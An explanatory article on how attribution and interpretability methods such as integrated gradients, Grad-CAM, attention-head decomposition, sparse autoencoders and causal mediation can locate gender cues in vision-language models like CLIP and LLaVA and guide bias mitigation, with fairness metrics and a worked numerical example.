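# Using explanation methods to guide bias mitigation in vision-language models: what attribution-based interventions can and cannot fix

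## Vision-language models, sensitive cues and the measurement of bias

A vision-language model (VLM) is a machine-learning model that processes images and text together. Some VLMs score how well a caption fits an image, while others describe an image or answer questions about it. People use them to search image collections, moderate content and describe surroundings to users who cannot see them. VLMs are trained on very large datasets of images and text, mostly from the web, and they learn unwanted patterns along with useful ones. For example, a model may label a woman in a white coat a nurse and a man in the same coat a doctor.

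Engineers need some idea of what produced such an error before they can correct it. Attribution methods estimate how much each image region, feature or internal component contributed to a prediction. An attribution-based intervention uses that estimate to choose a target, which it then masks, penalises or removes. Judging such a repair requires knowing how the models arrive at an answer and what a fair answer would look like.

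### How the two kinds of model produce an answer

The best-known model that compares images with text is CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training). Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained it on 400 million image-text pairs from the internet. CLIP has an image encoder, which turns a picture into a list of numbers called an embedding, and a text encoder, which turns a sentence into an embedding of the same length. During training, CLIP compares every image with every text in a batch of N pairs. Training raises the similarity of the N true pairs and lowers that of the N² − N false ones. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768 pairs, so each batch held more than a billion false pairs.

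Nothing in this procedure requires a list of occupations. A user who wants to sort photographs into doctors and nurses writes one prompt for each class, typically "A photo of a doctor." and "A photo of a nurse.", and CLIP picks the prompt whose embedding points most nearly in the same direction as the image's. With $f$ for the image encoder, $g$ for the text encoder and $p(y_i)$ for the prompt of class $i$, the prediction for an image $x$ is

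$$\hat{y} = \arg\max_i \frac{f(x)\cdot g(p(y_i))}{\|f(x)\|\,\|g(p(y_i))\|}$$

The fraction is the cosine similarity, which equals 1 when two vectors have the same direction. To get probabilities, CLIP multiplies the similarities by a learned scale factor and applies a softmax, a function that turns scores into positive numbers summing to 1. The scale factor can be as large as 100, which matters for bias because it turns small differences in similarity into large differences in probability. For example, if an image has similarity 0.26 with the nurse prompt and 0.24 with the doctor prompt, a scale of 100 gives probabilities of 88% and 12%. Anything in the picture that moves the embedding slightly toward one prompt can therefore determine the label, whether it is a stethoscope or long hair.

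Generative VLMs answer in words. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, describes them as a visual encoder, a language model and some mechanism that lets the language model use what the encoder produces. The encoder usually cuts the image into small squares called patches (a 224-by-224-pixel image makes 256 patches of 14 by 14 pixels) and computes a vector for each. LLaVA, which Liu, Li and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Visual Instruction Tuning*, joins the parts in a very simple way. It takes the image features $Z_v$ from CLIP's own encoder and multiplies them by a trained matrix $W$:

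$$H_v = W \cdot Z_v$$

The resulting vectors, the visual tokens, have the same size as the vectors that the language model uses for words. The language model processes them together with the question and then generates the answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time:

$$p(\text{answer} \mid \text{image}, \text{question}) = \prod_{i} p(x_i \mid \text{image}, \text{question}, x_1, \dots, x_{i-1})$$

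Each token depends on all the earlier ones, so a "he" near the start of a description can shape everything after it. Liu and colleagues kept CLIP's encoder fixed while they trained LLaVA. Associations in CLIP's image features can therefore pass into LLaVA, and the language model adds associations it learned from text. A gendered answer might come from the image features, the language model or the wording of the question.

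### Attributes, cues and proxies

A sensitive attribute is a characteristic, such as gender, race or age, on which a prediction should not improperly depend. The model receives pixels and words rather than the attribute itself. Sensitive cues are the parts of this input that carry information about the attribute, such as hair length, a beard or a pronoun in the question. A proxy is a cue that is not part of the attribute's definition but occurs with it often enough to stand in for it, such as a kitchen in the background or the colour of a uniform.

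Colour is a strong proxy for gender. In *Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input*, Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji (2026) took images of faceless construction workers and nurses and changed only the colour of the hat or scrubs. They scored how close a model's internal image tokens lay to male or female words. A pink hat cut the construction worker's male score by roughly half, and pink scrubs more than doubled the nurse's female score compared with blue scrubs. Blurring every face in a dataset would not remove these colour cues.

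Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such features redundant encodings and say they are why simply withholding the attribute from a model does not work. The US Supreme Court dealt with the same problem much earlier in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.*, when it ruled against an employer whose intelligence tests and diploma requirements correlated with race, although the employer had not explicitly decided by race. Feldman, Friedler and colleagues (2014), in *Certifying and removing disparate impact*, turned this reasoning into a test of whether the attribute can be predicted from all the remaining features. If no predictor does much better than chance, decisions based on those features cannot treat the groups very differently. Ordinary photographs of people would nearly always fail this test, so with images it is more useful to ask whether the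 model relies on the cue than whether the cue is present.

A model that relies on a sensitive cue may have learned a shortcut. The survey *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (2024) defines a spurious correlation as one between the target and a feature irrelevant to the intended task, and a shortcut as a model's reliance on that correlation. Its running example is a classifier that should tell waterbirds from landbirds by their bodies but uses the background instead. Some spurious correlations exist in the world, since waterbirds do spend more time on water. Others come from sampling, for instance if only the waterbird pictures carry a photographer's signature. Gender and occupation can correlate in both ways. About 87% of US nurses are women, and a web collection may exaggerate the imbalance. Predicting "nurse" from long hair improves accuracy on such data, so ordinary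 training does nothing to discourage it.

### When the use of a cue is legitimate

Whether a feature is relevant depends on the task. A model that classifies birds by habitat should use the background. Similarly, a captioning model may well be right to use gender cues to describe someone as a "woman", but it should not use those cues to choose between "doctor" and "nurse". Erasing all gender information from the model would prevent this misuse but also make the caption worse.

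Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *BioPro*, state this distinction as conditions that an edited captioning model should meet. They divide images into those that clearly show a person's gender and those that leave it ambiguous. The edit should bring the probability of a gendered word close to zero for ambiguous images and keep the probability of the correct gendered word about the same for clear ones. In both cases, the rest of the meaning should stay within a small tolerance. In one example, LLaVA-1.5 described a skateboarder of uncertain gender as "a young man". After the edit, it described the skateboarder as "a person" but still described a clearly visible woman on the phone as a woman. These conditions suit captions, but occupation labels need a stricter one because gender should not affect them even when it is obvious.

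Test sets need ambiguous images as well as clear ones. Marin-Llobet and colleagues showed four generative VLMs obscured figures in 15 occupations, with 60 images for each. Asked to describe what the person was doing, three of the four models avoided gendered words in essentially every case. Then the researchers asked, "If you had to guess, is this person male or female?" The models called the hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of images, although 92% of US hairdressers are women. Because the images don't show enough to answer the question, these figures measure the models' default guess, not their error rate in ordinary use. Clear photographs alone would not have revealed this default, since the same models report visible gender accurately. In all such experiments, "gender" means how a person looks to an annotator or a model, generally in two categories, which doesn't establish the person's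 identity.

### Measures of disparity

Let $Y = 1$ if the person in a photograph is a doctor, $\hat{Y} = 1$ if the model gives the label "doctor", and let $A$ be the person's apparent gender, $m$ or $f$. The simplest comparison is the accuracy gap:

$$\left|P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=m) - P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=f)\right|$$

Accuracy lumps together two different mistakes, missing a real doctor and calling someone else a doctor. Hardt and colleagues keep them apart. Their criterion of equal opportunity concerns only people who really are doctors, and the equal opportunity gap measures how far a model falls short of it:

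$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m, Y=1) - P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=f, Y=1)$$

Equalized odds is stricter. It requires equal rates among the doctors and also among everyone else, so that false positives are as frequent for one gender as for the other:

$$P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m, Y=y) = P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=f, Y=y) \quad \text{for } y = 0 \text{ and } y = 1$$

The disparate impact ratio leaves the truth out and compares only how often each group receives the label:

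$$\frac{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=f)}{P(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=m)}$$

A ratio of 1 means equal rates. Feldman and colleagues use the term disparate impact for ratios of 0.8 or below, a threshold taken from the "four-fifths rule" in US employment regulations. The regulation is less strict, since a selection rate below four-fifths of the highest group's will "generally be regarded" as evidence of adverse impact, and other evidence may be considered when the numbers are small. *The four-fifths rule is not disparate impact* (2022) criticizes researchers for treating the rule as the legal concept. The rule's official standing may also soon change, because the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission is close to rescinding its decades-old guidelines on inadvertent discrimination in hiring, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*. For a VLM, 0.8 is best treated as a convention.

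The ratio also doesn't measure whether the labels are correct, a weakness that Hardt and colleagues point out for equal selection rates in general. A model could correctly identify the doctors among the men, assign the label to women at random at the same rate, and score a perfect 1. Conversely, if 60% of the men in a test set and 30% of the women are doctors, a model that makes no errors scores 0.5.

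Worst-group accuracy, finally, reports only the group for which the model does worst. Researchers usually form the groups by crossing the attribute with the true class, which gives four of them here:

$$\min_{a,\,y}\; P(\hat{Y}=Y \mid A=a, Y=y)$$

### An edit that halves one gap and widens another

An example with invented numbers shows how much these measures can differ. A test set has 100 male doctors, 100 female doctors, 100 male non-doctors and 100 female non-doctors. The model correctly labels 70 of the male doctors and 50 of the female doctors as doctors. It also wrongly labels 20 of the male non-doctors and 10 of the female non-doctors as doctors.

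The model is right for 70 + 80 = 150 of the 200 men (75%) and 50 + 90 = 140 of the 200 women (70%), so the accuracy gap is 5 points. The equal opportunity gap is 70 − 50 = 20 points. The model labels 90 men (45%) and 60 women (30%) "doctor", a women-to-men ratio of 0.67.

An engineer then edits the model. Its results for men stay the same, but among the women it now recognises 45 doctors and produces no false positives.

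| Measure | Before the edit | After the edit |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 72.5% | 73.75% |
| Accuracy gap | 5 points | 2.5 points |
| Equal opportunity gap | 20 points | 25 points |
| Gap in false positives | 10 points | 20 points |
| Disparate impact ratio | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| Worst-group accuracy (female doctors) | 50% | 45% |

The edit has made the model less likely to call any woman a doctor. It produces ten fewer false positives but misses five more real doctors, and accuracy reflects only the net gain of five correct answers. An engineer who reported only the first two rows could truthfully say that the gap had halved and the model had improved overall, even though every other row got worse. Worst-group accuracy would also have improved, from 70% to 72.5%, if the only groups had been men and women.

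### Attribute, judge, intervene, measure again

None of these measures identifies the feature behind a disparity. Hardt and colleagues proved this for all tests that use only the true outcomes, the group memberships and the model's scores. They compare two scenarios for predicting whether people will repay a loan. In one, the best score combines a person's financial record with race, or with a stand-in such as the language spoken at home. In the other, the best score uses only wealth, which directly determines repayment and happens to differ by race. Only the first looks like profiling, but they constructed the scenarios so that outcomes, groups and scores have the same joint distribution in both, which means no such test can distinguish them. They add that access to the features also helps little unless someone attaches meaning to the features or makes causal assumptions about them.

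Repair is therefore a cycle. An engineer first uses an attribution method to identify what the model may have relied on, and a person then judges whether the task permits that reliance. The survey on shortcuts describes a case in lung imaging where researchers gave radiologists maps of the regions that mattered to a model, and the radiologists decided whether it was using signs of disease or irrelevant marks such as arrows and image borders. If the reliance is illegitimate, an engineer changes the input, the training or the internals of the model. Someone then measures the disparities again, using more than one metric and images that were not used to choose the edit.

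A large attribution does not guarantee that intervening on that component will reduce bias, so the new measurement is still needed. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models*, tested whether attribution predicted the results of intervention in a version of LLaVA-1.5. They asked the model whether a photograph showed a male or a female member of some occupation, then swapped the gender word. To measure a layer's effect, they replaced its activations with a blend that included activations from the original wording and recorded how much the answer shifted. They then intervened on six layers and measured how far a bias score fell over 1,000 samples. A layer's measured effect correlated only weakly with the resulting reduction (r = 0.33). The correlation rests on only six layers, and the gender cue came from the question, not the picture. But layer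 16 of the language model had the second-largest effect, and intervening there barely changed the bias score, while intervening on vision encoder layers with small effects reduced it substantially.

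## Methods for locating a sensitive cue inside a model

An attribution divides a model's score among the things that produced it. The idea is easiest to see in a linear model, whose score is a weighted sum of features. Suppose a model computes a "doctor" score from three features, each of which equals 1 if it is in the photograph and 0 if it isn't. A white coat has a weight of 2, a stethoscope has a weight of 1, and long hair has a weight of −1.5. For a photograph with all three, the score is

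$$(2 \times 1) + (1 \times 1) + (-1.5 \times 1) = 1.5$$

The coat adds 2 to the "doctor" score, the stethoscope adds 1 and the long hair subtracts 1.5, for a total of 1.5. Setting the hair feature to 0 removes that cue and raises the score to 3. If the model answers "doctor" only when the score is at least 2, it misses the doctor with long hair but recognises a doctor with short hair in the same clothes.

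A cue's contribution depends on both its weight and what is in the picture. In a photograph without a stethoscope, the stethoscope's weight is still 1 but it contributes nothing. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) point out in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* that engineers regularly inspect these products of weight and value when debugging linear models. The products also predict exactly how removing a cue will change a linear model's output. In a deep network, a cue such as long hair involves many pixels and internal values whose effects depend on one another, so it has no single weight. Attribution methods still try to recover something like the three terms.

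### Gradients and integrated gradients

One approach is to treat the network as linear in the neighbourhood of a single photograph. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, did this for an image classifier without a language component. For an image $I_0$ and a class $c$ with score $S_c$, they computed the gradient

$$w = \left.\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\right|_{I_0}$$

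which has one number for each colour channel of each pixel. Backpropagation, the same procedure that computes derivatives during training, finds all of them in a single pass. They then took the largest absolute value among each pixel's colour channels and displayed the results as a heatmap. The bright pixels are those where a small change would move the score most.

The gradient corresponds to the weight in the linear example, not to the contribution. Taking absolute values also discards the sign, so hair that lowers the "doctor" score looks the same as a coat that raises it. Multiplying the gradient by the pixel value gets closer to a contribution, but Sundararajan and colleagues showed that this product can still miss a feature completely. Their example is the function $f(x) = 1 - \text{ReLU}(1-x)$, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with 0. The output rises from 0 to 1 as $x$ goes from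 0 to 1, then stays flat. At $x = 2$ the gradient is 0, so the method assigns $x$ an attribution of 0 even though $x$ is the only input.

Their solution, integrated gradients, adds up the gradients along the way. It requires a baseline $x'$ that stands for the absence of any evidence, typically a black image, and follows the straight line from the baseline to the actual input $x$:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x_i')\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

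In the example, the gradient is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which is the whole change in $F$. The attributions always sum to this change, $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. In practice, the method approximates the integral with 20 to 300 gradient calculations.

Completeness doesn't determine how credit is divided among the inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues consider a model that outputs the smaller of two inputs, with values 1 and 3 and a baseline of 0 for both. Integrated gradients give all the credit to the input with value 1. Another complete method, which averages over the orders in which the inputs could be switched on, gives each input half. They call the choice between the two methods "somewhat subjective". This choice matters for proxies because a model might react to long hair only in combination with scrubs.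 The baseline also matters. With a black baseline, a black pixel gets an attribution of exactly 0 because $x_i - x_i'$ is 0, which is a problem if the cue is dark hair.

### From one input to an image-text pair

These methods are designed for a score that depends on one input, but CLIP's similarity score depends on both an image and a sentence. The simplest adaptation is to hold the sentence fixed, so that the score depends only on the image. *Understanding the Vulnerability of CLIP to Image Compression* (2023) fixes the class prompts and uses integrated gradients to attribute the classification loss (the negative logarithm of the true class's probability) to pixels.

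When CLIP chooses between "doctor" and "nurse" for an image, it picks the prompt with the higher similarity, so the quantity to attribute is the difference between the two similarities. A face may raise both equally because both prompts describe people, in which case it doesn't affect the choice. Integrated gradients are linear, so subtracting one prompt's attribution map from the other's gives the map for the difference.

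A map for a fixed sentence still doesn't show which words a region matched. *Off-the-Shelf Language-Vision Encoders Predict Human Gaze Preferences in Visual World Experiments* (2026) goes as far as to say that ordinary integrated gradients do not apply to models like CLIP, since the similarity comes from interactions between features of the two inputs. *Explaining Caption-Image Interactions in CLIP Models with Second-Order Attributions* (2024) extends the method to score pairs. For image patch $i$ and word $j$, the attribution is in essence

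$$A_{ij} = \sum_k J^{\text{image}}_{ki}\, J^{\text{text}}_{kj}$$

where $J^{\text{image}}_{ki}$ is the integrated gradient of patch $i$ for the $k$-th number in the image embedding, and $J^{\text{text}}_{kj}$ is the equivalent for word $j$ and the text embedding. The formula relies on the fact that CLIP's encoders work independently and meet only in the final product. *Explaining Similarity in Vision-Language Encoders with Weighted Banzhaf Interactions* (2025) uses game theory instead, and also argues that a faithful explanation needs the interactions. With the caption "a nurse with long hair", for instance, a strong link between the hair and the word "hair" is harmless, while a strong link between the hair and the word "nurse" suggests a shortcut. A map of the image alone would merge the two.

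### Grad-CAM

Pixel-level maps are often noisy. Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, moved the calculation to the last convolutional layer of an image network. That layer produces a stack of feature maps, small grids whose cells record how strongly some pattern appears in each part of the image. For class score $y^c$ and feature map $A^k$ with $Z$ cells, Grad-CAM first averages the gradient over the cells to get one weight per feature map:

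$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_i\sum_j \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}$$

It then adds up the maps with these weights and keeps only the positive part:

$$L^c = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

The result is a coarse heatmap, 14 by 14 cells in the networks that Selvaraju and colleagues mainly used. Because of the ReLU, it shows only evidence for the class. In the white coat example, the "doctor" heatmap would omit the hair, even though the hair changes the answer. To find it, an engineer would have to request the "nurse" heatmap as well, or reverse the sign of the gradients, which Selvaraju and colleagues suggest for finding regions that count against a class.

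"Grad-CAM: Visual Explanations from Deep Networks via Gradient-based Localization" describes using heatmaps to look for bias in VGG-16, an image classifier without a language component. The researchers trained it to separate doctors from nurses using the top 250 results for each from an image search engine. It did well on other search results but reached only 82% accuracy on the test set. The heatmaps highlighted faces and hairstyles, and the classifier was labelling several female doctors as nurses and male nurses as doctors. The search results were heavily skewed, with men in 78% of the doctor images and women in 93% of the nurse images. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses, keeping the number of images per class the same, accuracy rose to 90% on a more balanced test set. The heatmaps suggested where to look in the training data but did not themselves fix the problem.

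Grad-CAM heatmaps are only a rough guide to which parts of an image affect the network's score. Selvaraju and colleagues covered patches of each image and recorded how much the score changed. The rank correlation between these changes and the heatmaps was 0.254, higher than for the earlier methods they compared but still low.

The target $y^c$ can be any differentiable output, so the method can be used with models that generate text. For a captioning model, Selvaraju and colleagues used the log probability of the caption. For one caption that mentioned a man and a pizza but not the woman nearby, the heatmap covered only the man and the pizza. With a generative VLM, the target could be the probability of a single token such as "he".

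CLIP presents a technical obstacle. Its most common image encoder is a vision transformer, which processes the patches together with an extra "class token" and computes the image embedding from the class token alone. The final patch vectors play no part in the similarity, so their gradient is zero. Grad-CAM can use the layer before instead, but the heatmaps tend to highlight unrelated spots. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Grad-ECLIP*, designed a version for this architecture. It uses the attention layer, where the class token collects information from the patches. Each patch $i$ offers a value vector $v_i$, and a comparison between the class token's "query" and the patch's "key" determines how much of that vector the class token takes. The importance of a patch is

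$$H_i = \text{ReLU}\Big(\sum_c w_c\,\lambda_i\,v_{ic}\Big), \qquad w_c = \frac{\partial S}{\partial o_c}$$

where $S$ is the image-text similarity, $o_c$ is the $c$-th number in the attention layer's output for the class token, and $\lambda_i$ is the match between query and key, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1. The rescaling replaces CLIP's own attention weights, which concentrate on so few patches that they make poor heatmaps. With the prompt "holding", the result highlights a person's hands, and with "standing" it highlights the legs.

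To test the heatmaps, the researchers deleted pixels from 50,000 ImageNet photographs in order of importance, 0.5% at a time, and measured how fast CLIP's accuracy fell. They also ran the process in reverse, inserting the most important pixels first. Grad-ECLIP did best on the two tests combined. However, Sundararajan and colleagues warn of a known weakness in deletion tests, which is that a score may drop only because a half-deleted image is unlike the images the network was trained on.

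### Attention-IoU

A person can look at a few dozen heatmaps, but a claim about a whole dataset needs a number. Serianni, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Attention IoU*, measure how much two maps overlap. The name comes from "intersection over union", a standard measure of overlap between two regions. They rescale each map so that its values sum to 1 and then compute

$$\frac{\sum_{ij} (\hat M_1)_{ij}(\hat M_2)_{ij}}{\sum_{ij}\left(\frac{(\hat M_1)_{ij}+(\hat M_2)_{ij}}{2}\right)^2}$$

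Identical maps score 1 and maps with no overlap score 0. Scores in between can seem high for the amount of overlap. For example, if a mask covers one cell and a heatmap puts half its weight on that cell and half on a neighbouring one, the score is 0.5 / 0.625 = 0.8.

Serianni and colleagues use the formula in two ways, both with Grad-CAM heatmaps from image-only classifiers (ResNets). The mask score compares a heatmap with a hand-drawn or known region, such as the outline of a bird. The heatmap score compares the heatmaps for two attributes, such as "blond hair" and "male", so it needs no mask. They take the gradient of the absolute value of the classifier's score to include evidence for a negative answer.

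The mask score, which measures the overlap between heatmap and bird, was tested on Waterbirds, a synthetic dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds. As the share of training birds on their matching background rose from 50% to 100%, the score fell from 0.72 to 0.42 and worst-group accuracy fell from 81% to 21%. The score follows the bias on this dataset, although accuracy falls much more steeply.

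On CelebA, about 200,000 celebrity photographs with 40 yes-or-no labels each, the heatmap for "wearing lipstick" was almost the same as the one for "male" (a similarity score of 0.94). The classifier was evidently using the eyes, eyebrows, nose and hair as well as the mouth. The predictions for "blond hair" and "wavy hair" correlated about equally with those for "male" (0.34 and 0.37), but the heatmap for blond hair was more similar to the one for "male" (0.72 against 0.65). Serianni and colleagues then retrained the classifiers on subsets in which the correlation with "male" was weaker or stronger. The similarity score for wavy hair changed with the correlation, but the score for blond hair did not. They suspect an unlabelled confounder, in which case rebalancing the labels would have little effect on the score for blond hair.

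A high score can also arise just because two features are in the same place, since the maps show where a feature is but not its colour, shape or texture. "Eyeglasses" scored 0.86 against "male", though the two are only weakly correlated. When the researchers trained a gender classifier only on people with glasses, it relied mainly on the mouth. The original models had apparently used different features in the same part of the face.

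Wu and Cai (2025), in *SegDebias*, adapted the score to CLIP. They averaged the class token's attention weights over all heads and layers, kept the smallest set of patches that held half of the total weight, and computed the ordinary overlap with the mask. But these attention weights don't depend on the text prompt, so they cannot show which class a region supports.

### Splitting CLIP's embedding among attention heads

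Heatmaps locate a cue in the image. To locate it inside the model, Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition*, took advantage of the way a transformer is built. Each layer adds its output to a running total, so the final embedding is a sum of what all the layers added. An attention layer's output is in turn a sum over its attention heads, parallel units that each move information from the patches to the class token, and a head's output is a sum over patches. With $c_{i,l,h}$ for what head $h$ in layer $l$ adds from patch $i$,

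$$f(I) = \sum_{l}\sum_{h}\sum_{i} c_{i,l,h} + \text{other terms}$$

The other terms are the starting value and the output of the MLP blocks, the parts of each layer that process every token separately. Their direct effect is small. When Gandelsman and colleagues mean-ablated the MLP terms, replacing them with their averages over many images, the ImageNet accuracy of the CLIP model ViT-L/14 fell only from 75.25% to 74.12%. They could also mean-ablate all attention layers except the last four without much loss. In ViT-L/14, those four layers have a total of 64 heads.

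Every term in the sum is a vector in CLIP's shared image-text space, so its dot product with the embedding of "A photo of a nurse." is how much the term adds to the match with that prompt (before CLIP divides by the length of the image embedding). This is much like the white coat example, except that the contributions belong to heads and patches instead of named features. Summing over patches gives one contribution per head, and summing over heads gives one per patch, which can be shown as a heatmap.

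Gandelsman and colleagues wrote an algorithm, TextSpan, to label the heads. It collects a head's outputs for many images and computes their dot products with the embeddings of 3,498 sentences, mostly image descriptions generated by ChatGPT. It picks the sentence whose dot products vary most from image to image, on the reasoning that a head's role is defined by what it distinguishes. It then removes that sentence's direction from the outputs and the remaining embeddings, and repeats. For one head, the top sentences included "Image with six subjects" and "Image with four people", so its role seems to be counting. Other heads specialise in colours, shapes or places. When the researchers reduced each head's output to the part that its 60 best sentences could express, accuracy was still 72.77%.

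The decomposition also works on heads and patches together. In a photograph of the Eiffel Tower, the patches that pushed a location head toward the text "Photo taken in Paris, France" were those showing the tower.

Not all heads had a clear role, and some may have one only in combination with others. The method also counts only direct effects. If an early head detects long hair and a later head uses that information, the method attributes the whole effect to the later head. *Quantifying and Enabling the Interpretability of CLIP-like Models* (2024) applied TextSpan to six CLIP models and used ChatGPT to name the property that each head's sentences shared. The two largest models had the lowest entanglement scores (0.34 and 0.36, versus 0.44 to 0.54 for the smaller ones), which suggests that head labels are more trustworthy in larger models.

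### Concept directions for gender and age

TextSpan can only select from the sentences it receives, and a pool of general image descriptions may not name any gender roles. Yasser, Phunjanna and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder*, added 42 occupations and six demographic categories to the pool. If "female" appears among the 20 texts that best explain a head's output, the head probably carries gender information.

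Yasser and colleagues also measured this more directly with concept directions, which are vectors that stand for ideas in the model's internal space. Earlier methods obtained a concept direction by training a classifier on labelled example images. Since CLIP puts text and images in the same space, Yasser and colleagues instead averaged the embeddings of five texts, such as "Man", "Masculine face" and "He" for the male direction. For each head and occupation, they averaged the head's output over all photographs of people in that occupation. They then computed the cosine similarity of this average with the occupation's direction and with each demographic direction.

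The researchers flagged a head if it passed two thresholds. Its similarity to one demographic direction had to exceed its similarity to the next closest by a set margin, which excludes heads that respond to people in general. It also needed a minimum similarity to the occupation, since a head unrelated to the task is unlikely to influence the answer. The researchers tried 2,400 pairs of thresholds and kept the pair for which ablating the flagged heads reduced bias the most without lowering accuracy. They chose this pair using the evaluation images and acknowledge that this risks circularity. As a check, they ablated random heads from the same layers, which had no comparable effect on gender bias.

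Text-based directions for occupation and gender are also not cleanly separate, because CLIP's embedding of "nurse" may itself lean toward "woman". Guimard, Bartsch and colleagues (2026) measured this mixing in *SEM*. They trained a simple classifier to read professions from CLIP's text embeddings, using data balanced by gender or race, and then tried to predict gender or race from the profession scores alone. On a scale from 0 (all of this information leaks through) to 1 (none does), CLIP's embeddings scored as low as 0.05 to 0.15.

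### Sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an auxiliary network that tries to separate such mixtures. It turns an embedding $z$ into a much longer list of feature activations $h$, nearly all of them zero, and then rebuilds the embedding from that list:

$$h = \text{ReLU}(W_e(z - b)), \qquad \hat z = W_d h + b$$

Training adjusts the matrices $W_e$ and $W_d$ and the offset $b$ so that $\hat z$ is close to $z$ while few features are active. Each column of $W_d$ is one feature's direction, and the embedding is approximately a sum of the active features' directions. Researchers hope that each feature will correspond to a single idea. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs with 30,000 features on CLIP's image representations and allowed only 64 to be active at a time. On the leakage test of Guimard and colleagues, SAE features scored 1.7 to 2.6 times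 higher than the original embeddings for gender and 5.6 to 5.7 times higher for race.

The features have no names at first, and researchers have tied them to concepts in different ways. Dreyer and colleagues find the images that activate a feature most strongly, average their embeddings, and choose the text label with the greatest similarity. Guimard and colleagues, who work on text embeddings, start from the sensitive attribute. For the class "male", they run prompts such as "a photo of a man." through CLIP and the SAE and take each feature's median activation, $m_c(j)$. They compare this with the feature's activation $h_p(j)$ on a set $P$ of neutral prompts:

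$$S^c_{\text{gen}}(j) = \frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{p \in P} \mathbf{1}\big(m_c(j) > h_p(j)\big)$$

The first score is the share of neutral prompts on which a feature is less active than on the "male" prompts. A feature for "person" would also score highly, so a second score compares the "male" prompts with those for the other gender classes. A feature that scores highly on both is probably specific to men.

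Such a label describes what a feature encodes. Whether the feature influences a particular answer is a separate matter, and Dreyer and colleagues estimate that by multiplying its activation $a_j$ by the gradient of the similarity $y$:

$$R_j \approx a_j \frac{\partial y}{\partial a_j}$$

This attribution is again weight times value, and it approximates how much the similarity would drop if the feature's activation were set to zero. A feature that is inactive in an image gets an attribution of 0 for that image, even if its direction is close to "nurse".

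Comparing the two kinds of score can also reveal cues that nobody thought to look for. Dreyer and colleagues flag features that matter a lot to a prediction but match none of the expected labels. They also flag features whose attribution for a new image is more than three standard deviations above the usual level. A demographic concept direction only detects attributes that someone has already named.

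### Causal mediation and activation replacement

Gradients estimate the effect of changing something inside the model, while activation replacement measures it by making the change. Causal mediation analysis uses these experiments to measure how much of an effect passes through a given component. Zhao and colleagues, whose LLaVA experiments appear in the previous section, trace its use on language models to 2020 work by Vig and others, which found that gender bias in the text-only model GPT-2 involved about 4% of its neurons.

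In the LLaVA experiments, let $T = 0$ be the original question ("Is there a male nurse in the photo?") and $T = 1$ the one with the gender swapped. $M(0)$ and $M(1)$ are the activations of one layer in each case, and $Y$ is the model's tendency to answer "yes". Averaged over many photographs, the total effect is

$$\text{TE} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(0, M(0))$$

To find the part that passes through the layer, the researchers run the swapped question again but replace the layer's activations with those from the original question:

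$$\text{IE} = Y(1, M(1)) - Y(1, M(0))$$

This is the indirect effect. The remainder, TE − IE, is the direct effect, which occurs through every other route. The size of the indirect effect depends partly on the blend, which Zhao and colleagues set at 40% original and 60% swapped.

For the 7-billion-parameter LLaVA-1.5 on photographs from FACET, a dataset with occupation labels, the total effect was −0.116 on the scale of the model's raw scores. The last layer of the language model (layer 31) had an indirect effect of −0.076, or 65% of the total. Layer 0 accounted for 33% and layer 16 for 59%. Unlike the contributions of attention heads, these percentages don't add up to 100, because each layer also passes on what earlier layers computed. In the 13-billion-parameter version, layer 31 had a share of 111%, which means the direct effect ran slightly in the opposite direction.

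Applying the method to a visual cue instead of a word would require pairs of images that differ only in that cue, like Marin-Llobet and colleagues' images of recoloured hats and scrubs.

### What each output can direct

In the linear example, an engineer who has found the −1.5 could hide the hair in the photograph or delete its weight, and the score would be 3 either way. Penalising the weight during training would shrink it, but might also change the weights for the coat and the stethoscope. In a deep network these operations are quite different, and the form of the attribution limits which ones the engineer can use.

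| Method | Output | What it can direct |
|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients, Grad-CAM, Grad-ECLIP | A heatmap for one image | A pixel mask or a training penalty |
| Attention-IoU | An overlap score for each attribute | The choice of attributes to correct, or a training penalty |
| Head decomposition, TextSpan, concept directions | Heads with labels or similarity scores | Removal of heads |
| SAE | Features with links to gender or race | Removal or weakening of features |
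| Causal mediation | An effect for each layer or other component | Replacement or weakening of activations |

Thresholding a heatmap turns it into a pixel mask. Selvaraju and colleagues kept everything above 15% of the maximum when they used Grad-CAM to draw boxes around objects. A mask can also come from a segmentation model. Wu and Cai use one to outline the bird or hair that the task is about, then alter the rest of the image until it favours none of the class prompts. Any mask removes everything in its region, so it can hide a pink hat but cannot remove only the hat's colour.

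A training penalty uses the heatmap as part of the loss. If $H_i$ is the heat in cell $i$ and $m_i$ is 1 inside the relevant region and 0 outside it, the simplest version is

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{task}} + \gamma \sum_i H_i\,(1 - m_i)$$

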